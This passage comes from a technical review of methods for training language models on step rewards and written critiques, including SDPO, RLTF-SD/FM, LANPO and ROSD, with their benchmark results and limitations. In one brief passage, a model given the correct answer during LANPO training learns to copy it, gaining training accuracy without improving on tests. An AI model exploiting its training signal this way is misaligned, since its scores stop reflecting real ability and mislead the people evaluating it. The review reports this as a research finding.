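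Process-only training beat outcome-only training by ten points, which is too large a gap to come from the choice of test questions. But the researchers trained each version only once, and results can vary between training runs. The version with 10 per cent process reward did 4.5 points worse than outcome-only training, even though its reward was almost the same. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the process and outcome rewards conflict, but random variation could also explain the drop.

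The two versions also learned from different information. The process reward used the intermediate calculations in a human solution, the last of which usually produces the final answer. A model that failed a problem could still get partial credit for the calculations it got right. This may be why process-only training did best here, although segment scores alone did badly in GRPO-VPS.

The paper's table shows that process-only training produced a smaller share of valid solutions than outcome-only training (22 against 40 per cent) and solution lengths further from the reference (an average difference of 6.5 steps against 3.6). The abstract states the reverse on both points. The share of steps that matched the reference was also lower after process-only training (0.64 against 0.77), even though the process reward directly encouraged such matches. The researchers describe long solutions that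 repeat steps or stray from the right calculation before returning to it.

Giving the final answer 10 per cent of the reward lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the share of valid solutions from 0.22 to 0.60. This result comes from only 45 questions and one training run, so it should be tested on larger models, preferably with human raters checking the steps, as Uesato and colleagues did.

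## Training on written critiques

A step score can show a model where an attempt went wrong, while a written critique can also explain what to write instead. HELiX, the algorithm with a regret bound for language feedback, keeps this feedback in the model's prompt without changing the model's weights. But users usually want a good answer on the first attempt, so researchers also look for ways to train models on critiques. Some of these methods use a *scalar reward*, a single number for the whole attempt, and others try to do without one.

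### Rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to match the predictions of another, the teacher. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same model in both roles. Their method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), works as follows:

1. The student answers a question $x$ with a text $y$.
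2. The environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message from a failed program.
3. The *self-teacher*, which is the same model with $f$ in its prompt, rereads $y$. It writes nothing new, and only recalculates the probability of each possible next token at every position.
4. Training moves the student's own probabilities, calculated without $f$, towards the self-teacher's.

The loss adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities:

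$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_t \text{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training holds the second distribution fixed so that the self-teacher doesn't drift towards the student and ignore the feedback.

Reducing this loss amounts to ordinary policy-gradient training with a different advantage for each token. In the version of GRPO that Hübotter and colleagues use, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the two advantages are

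$$A^{\text{GRPO}}=r-\bar r,\qquad A_t^{\text{SDPO}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $r$ is the attempt's reward and $\bar r$ is the group's average.

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The correct code is now `range(1, n)`, so the model should have closed the bracket where it wrote the plus sign. The table uses invented probabilities and a hypothetical group of four attempts, in which one succeeded and this one failed.

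| Possible token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `+` after `n` | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.25 |
| `)` after `n`, which the model didn't write | 0.08 | 0.88 | +2.40 | none |

GRPO penalises every token of the failed attempt equally. SDPO leaves the harmless tokens alone, penalises the mistake and encourages the correction, even though the correction does not appear in the attempt. When Hübotter and colleagues ran the example with Qwen3-8B, the self-teacher disagreed with only a few tokens, around the end of the range.

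SDPO's loss contains no reward, but the method still uses information about which attempts succeeded. If another attempt in the group solved the problem, the self-teacher also receives that solution, which a test or an answer checker must first identify. The advantage also reflects only the self-teacher's assessment. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased with respect to the expected reward, whereas GRPO's advantage is unbiased.

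### SDPO's gains over GRPO

The main experiment used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 competitive-programming problems from early 2025. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The researchers trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 problems, withholding only half of each problem's test cases during training, so the result doesn't show that SDPO helps with new problems.

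Both the text and the separate advantages for each token contributed to SDPO's accuracy. When the researchers gave every token in an attempt the same advantage, the average for that attempt, accuracy fell but still exceeded GRPO's. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9 per cent with only error messages as feedback, 42.6 per cent with only successful attempts, and 48.3 per cent with both. Adding the student's failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered the accuracy with both to 44.5 per cent, because the self-teacher then stayed too close to that attempt.

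SDPO can also run without written feedback, using successful attempts alone. After five hours of training, two models averaged 70.2 per cent with SDPO and 66.6 per cent with GRPO across four sets of science questions and one of tool use. Most of this lead comes from Olmo3-7B's chemistry scores, which were 80.0 per cent with SDPO and 56.7 per cent with GRPO. Across the other nine model-task combinations, SDPO's average lead is about one point. GRPO scored higher in biology with both models (59.9 to 56.8 per cent and 55.8 to 52.8) and in tool use with Olmo3-7B (65.0 to 62.1).

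A model that can't make good use of feedback in its prompt is a poor self-teacher. SDPO barely beat GRPO with Qwen3-0.6B and did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A weighted average of the two methods' advantages, with 90% of the weight on GRPO's, worked much better than SDPO alone for Qwen3-0.6B and slightly worse for Qwen3-8B.

SDPO can also be used to search for one correct solution to a single problem, where overfitting does no harm. Hübotter and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on one hard programming question at a time. GRPO can't learn until an attempt succeeds, but SDPO can learn from error messages from the first failure. On nine very hard questions, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2 per cent of runs, compared with 41.5 per cent for independent sampling and 35.6 per cent for a long conversation with the feedback in the prompt. The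 self-teacher's corrections were useful even though it almost never solved these questions at the start.

### Learning from revised answers

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, have the model rewrite its answer instead of rereading it. Their first method, RLTF-SD, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A judge writes a critique.
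3. The model writes a revised answer with the critique in view.
4. Training changes the probability of the revised answer as a response to the *original* question, without the critique.

RLTF-SD does use a scalar reward. It makes good revisions more likely and bad ones less likely, and the strength of each update is the revision's reward minus a baseline. The usual choice of baseline, the average reward of the group's revisions, causes a problem when critiques work well, because a group whose revisions all score the same gives no update, as in GRPO. For a group of $N$ revisions that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance that all of them score the same is

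$$p^N+(1-p)^N$$

If 95 per cent of answers written after a critique are correct, all the answers will be correct in about 66 per cent of groups of eight. The model would learn nothing from those groups, even if it still fails most questions at the first attempt.

Song and colleagues therefore subtract the average reward of the *first* answers from each revision's reward. If two of eight first answers are right, the baseline is 0.25, so a correct revision gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. The signal from correct revisions disappears only when all the first answers are correct too.

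Strictly, the update should also correct for the model having read a critique before writing the revision. An unbiased version multiplies each update by the ratio of the revision's probability without the critique to its probability with the critique. For long texts, this ratio can be very large or very small because small differences at each token multiply. Song and colleagues leave out the correction, which introduces some bias but made training more stable and improved the final results in their tests.

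### Predicting the critique

The second method, RLTF-FM, adds a task to ordinary reinforcement learning. After each answer, the model predicts the judge's critique, and training raises the probability it assigns to the real one. The reinforcement learning part still uses scalar rewards for both the first and the revised answer.

According to the paper, learning to write critiques can improve a model's answers because critiques provide a signal on every failure, while rewards provide very little when successes are rare. Predicting critiques can also develop internal representations that the model needs for solving the task. The supporting theorems cover only the early stage of training, with a fixed set of attempts and a simplified model.

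In the experiments, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) learned from critiques written by a Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters). The table shows the quality of Llama's first answers, which it wrote without a critique. In "GRPO, two turns", the model also saw critiques and revised its answers during training, but it learned from rewards alone.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, two turns | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
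| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
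| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

In two of the three puzzles, training with critiques improved the model's first answer only when the loss trained the model to retain them. The exception was Binary Matrix, where two-turn GRPO had already reached 95 per cent. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, at two to eight points on MATH500.

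The content of the critiques mattered. RLTF-SD did worse when Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But the judge was about thirty times as large as the learner, so some of the gain may come from the judge's knowledge of how to solve the tasks. Training the learner directly on the judge's solutions would be a useful comparison, but the main results don't include it.

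### Treating feedback as a description

SDPO uses feedback as advice for another try. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats feedback as a description of the answer that received it. The method puts the critique before the question and trains the model to produce the answer that drew that critique. If a reviewer called an answer incoherent, the model learns to write incoherently when given that critique. At test time, the user puts praise before the question, and the model produces the kind of answer that tends to receive such praise.

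If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $P(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ to question $x$ draws critique $c$, the ideal result of this training is

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y)$$

Suppose the original model writes a clear, correct answer 10 per cent of the time, and reviewers call 80 per cent of those answers "correct and clear" but say the same of 5 per cent of the others. With that praise in the prompt, the share of clear, correct answers should rise to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64 per cent.

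After this first stage, the model answers new questions with praise in its prompt, a reviewer criticises the answers, and the model continues training on the new pairs. Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the reviewer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent in the first stage and to 38.7 per cent in the second. GRPO reached 38.4 per cent with numerical scores from the same reviewer as rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how the method would perform against GRPO with an exact answer checker.

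The model clearly learned what the critiques meant. Its accuracy on MATH500 was 68.5 per cent with praise in the prompt and 17.1 per cent with harsh criticism. This sensitivity also made training unstable. When the praise mentioned conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers, earned more praise for brevity and shortened them further, so the researchers had to remove comments about length.

The loss contains no reward, but the training procedure still uses scores. In the first stage, the researchers kept only questions with both right and wrong answers and picked one of each. They also used the reviewer's numerical scores to decide which comments counted as praise.

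### Text for exploration, rewards for learning

*LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stores summaries of the model's past attempts and sometimes shows them to the model before it tries a problem. It then trains the model on an ordinary scalar reward with a GRPO-style update, so the text affects only which attempts the model makes.

Two simpler versions failed. When given the correct answer to the problem it was working on, the model learned to copy it, so its training accuracy rose quickly but its test accuracy was no better than GRPO's. When given correct solutions to other problems, the model learned to ignore them, since answering directly was easier and earned the same reward.

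To prevent copying, LANPO has the model criticise and revise its own earlier attempt without telling it whether that attempt was right. To make other problems' solutions useful, LANPO retrieves only similar problems and condenses their solutions into general principles and common pitfalls. The model must discuss this advice before answering.

A 14-billion-parameter model answering without any stored text averaged 62.3 per cent accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks after GRPO, 64.0 per cent after training with self-criticism, and 64.9 per cent after training with advice from similar problems. Combining self-criticism and advice gave 62.9 per cent, less than either did alone. The model trained with self-criticism reached 67.8 per cent when it could also revise its answers at test time, but this takes extra computation.

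| Method | What the text does | Where scores enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SDPO | changes the self-teacher's predictions | select the successful attempts that the self-teacher sees |
| RLTF-SD | helps the model revise its answer | weight each revision in the update |
| RLTF-FM | serves as a target for prediction | drive the accompanying reinforcement learning |
| Luo and colleagues | describes the answer to be produced | select training pairs and praise |
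| LANPO | guides new attempts | drive the whole update |

### Lost expressions of doubt

Models trained with SDPO write much shorter answers, averaging less than a third the length of GRPO's in the science and tool-use experiments. Hübotter and colleagues present this as more efficient reasoning. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, argue that the missing text can be important. A self-teacher that has seen a solution doesn't need to express uncertainty, so it assigns low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe". A student without the solution may need such words to notice a mistake and change its approach.

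They first gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model different amounts of help on 100 problems that it usually failed:

| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

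They then trained the model on 800 correct answers from the first row or 800 from the last. AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 54.8 to 51.0 per cent with the unaided answers and to 20.2 per cent with the aided ones. Every training example was correct, so correctness alone doesn't make an answer worth imitating. Training with SDPO on a large set of mathematics problems lowered AIME accuracy by about 40 per cent, while GRPO raised it slightly. Showing the self-teacher only the final write-up made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it.

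Since aided answers are also much shorter and skip exploratory work, the loss of doubt might be only a side effect of these changes. Kim and colleagues tested this by running GRPO with a penalty on ten words that express doubt. The answers got shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO. This is evidence that such words contribute to accuracy, but the penalty could also have suppressed the checks that usually follow "wait", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of expressing doubt from the effect of acting on it.

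SDPO did well elsewhere partly because the training problems varied little. The chemistry questions in the original experiments come from only six types of problem, and LiveCodeBench v6 has only 131 problems. When trained on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO raised the training score quickly and made answers up to eight times shorter, but with 512 problems it fell behind GRPO. A model that confidently applies a routine may do well on familiar problems even if it fails on new ones.

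### SDPO on new problems

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues reproduced the SDPO experiments with the original settings. They then changed the evaluation by splitting the LiveCodeBench problems into two equal halves and training on only one. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps with three models, four times each.

SDPO's early advantage on the training problems reappeared. After 80 steps, Qwen3-8B scored 48.6 per cent with SDPO and 43.8 per cent with GRPO. By step 200, GRPO had overtaken it, at 50.9 to 48.9 per cent. On the half that the models had never seen, accuracy changed as follows over the 200 steps:

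| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

SDPO's gains carried over to new test cases for the training problems. The models had therefore learned programs that solved those problems, but they had not become better at solving others. The unseen half contains only about 65 problems, so a three-point change is about two problems. But the pattern holds across all three models, and Olmo's loss is too large to dismiss.

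When Qwen3-8B was trained separately on four sciences and tool use, SDPO and GRPO reached nearly the same average accuracy in the training subject, at 66.1 and 67.0 per cent. SDPO was clearly better in chemistry and GRPO in tool use. But training with SDPO on any one of the sciences lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by about one point. Hübotter and colleagues had found little forgetting on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following after training on LiveCodeBench, so how much a model forgets seems to depend on the training task.

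Adhinarta and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose the self-teacher's probability for every complete answer $y$ were

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\beta$ is a positive constant and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. SDPO's token advantages for an answer would then add up to $R/\beta-\log Z$, so a right answer's total would always exceed a wrong one's by $1/\beta$. The paper proves that learning from this ideal teacher moves the weights in the same direction as reward-based training. A real self-teacher may instead prefer answers that resemble the solution in its prompt, whether or not they are right.

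To check this, the researchers used cosine similarity to compare SDPO's first update with the update that would most increase the reward on unseen problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-8B, the similarity was −0.17 for SDPO and +0.12 for GRPO. For each of the other two models, SDPO's similarity was close to zero and lower than GRPO's.

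This measure covers only a very small first step, and it didn't predict the results for OPSD, another self-distillation method in the same study. OPSD's updates also pointed away from higher reward, yet one version raised Qwen3-8B's average on three mathematics competitions from 19.3 to 44.6 per cent when the model answered without its long reasoning mode. In that version, the self-teacher had the reasoning mode switched on but saw no solution. The student reached 33.1 per cent when the self-teacher saw the right solution, and 33.2 per cent when it saw the solution to a different problem. The student had therefore learned to reason at length and had gained nothing from the solutions.

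### Collapse in search agents

*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (Yang, Meng and Wen, 2026) applied the method to a model that alternates between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The feedback was a successful attempt at the same question, and the loss covered only the text the model wrote, not the passages it retrieved.

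The share of correct answers stayed near zero for much of training, although the self-teacher often did better than the student. The model produced stock patterns of reasoning and searching that looked varied but had little to do with the question. Yang and colleagues call this *decoding collapse*. If the student and self-teacher both predict the same stock phrases, their predictions can agree closely even when the answers are wrong, so the loss does little to correct the student.

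The collapse also leaves less feedback to train on. The model made five attempts per question, and the self-teacher needed at least one success among them. If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, only about one in ten groups of five contains a success, and the rest contribute nothing. An error message or critique wouldn't require a successful attempt, but the experiment included neither.

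The self-teacher also has information that the student lacks. After seeing a successful search, it can predict the next step as if the evidence had already been found, while the student still has to look for it. Giving a successful attempt to a separate, stronger teacher also made its guidance less effective, so the weakness of the 3-billion-parameter model isn't the whole explanation. But the study doesn't show how much of the collapse comes from using a base model and how much from the search task.

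### Repairing the self-teacher

One fix is to make the self-teacher change more slowly than the student, either by keeping the original weights or by using a slow moving average of the student's. In the search experiments, a moving average did better than a fixed self-teacher and raised the final score from the base model's 0.114 to 0.206, still well below the 0.348 that GRPO reached. In mathematics, Kim and colleagues found that a fixed self-teacher did better than a moving average with the same rate of 5 per cent per update. Their moving-average self-teacher became more confident along with the student, which made the loss of doubt worse. The results may differ because a weak model needs a self-teacher that improves, while a strong reasoning model has more to lose from drifting.

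Combining self-distillation with scalar rewards hasn't worked reliably. It helped the smallest model that Hübotter and colleagues tested, but it made GRPO worse in the search experiments. Adhinarta and colleagues mention newer methods that keep GRPO's reward-based update and use the self-teacher only to adjust each token's weight, but didn't test them.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Imitation* that SDPO often puts its corrections in the wrong place. They took failed attempts at science questions, located the sentence with the first error, and measured how strongly the self-teacher disagreed with each token. In all three subjects they examined, the average disagreement was greater in the valid text before the error than in the erroneous sentence. A self-teacher that has seen one solution also disagrees with wording and valid approaches that differ from it. The invented "Don't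 include n" figures show the ideal case, in which the feedback is a short instruction and there is no alternative solution to copy.

Their method, ROSD, makes the model reflect on each failure before any distillation takes place:

1. The model compares the failed attempt with the shortest successful attempt at the same question.
2. It writes a short explanation of what went wrong and how to fix it, and quotes the first wrong sentence.
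3. The self-teacher sees this explanation instead of the full solution.
4. The loss covers only the text from the quoted sentence onwards.

For a successful attempt, the model summarises the main idea, and the loss covers the whole answer. ROSD turns a solution into something closer to a written critique. Like VPPO, it separates the correct opening of an attempt from what follows the first error, but in ROSD the model being trained has to find that error itself. If it quotes a sentence too late in the attempt, the real mistake goes uncorrected. If the program can't match the quotation to the attempt, ROSD corrects the whole text instead.

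Zhao and colleagues report that ROSD beat both SDPO and GRPO with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and that it avoided the late collapse they saw with SDPO. ROSD needs at least one success and one failure in each group, so it can't learn from questions that the model always fails. They also trained and tested each model within the same subject, so their results don't show whether ROSD prevents the losses in other subjects that Adhinarta and colleagues found.
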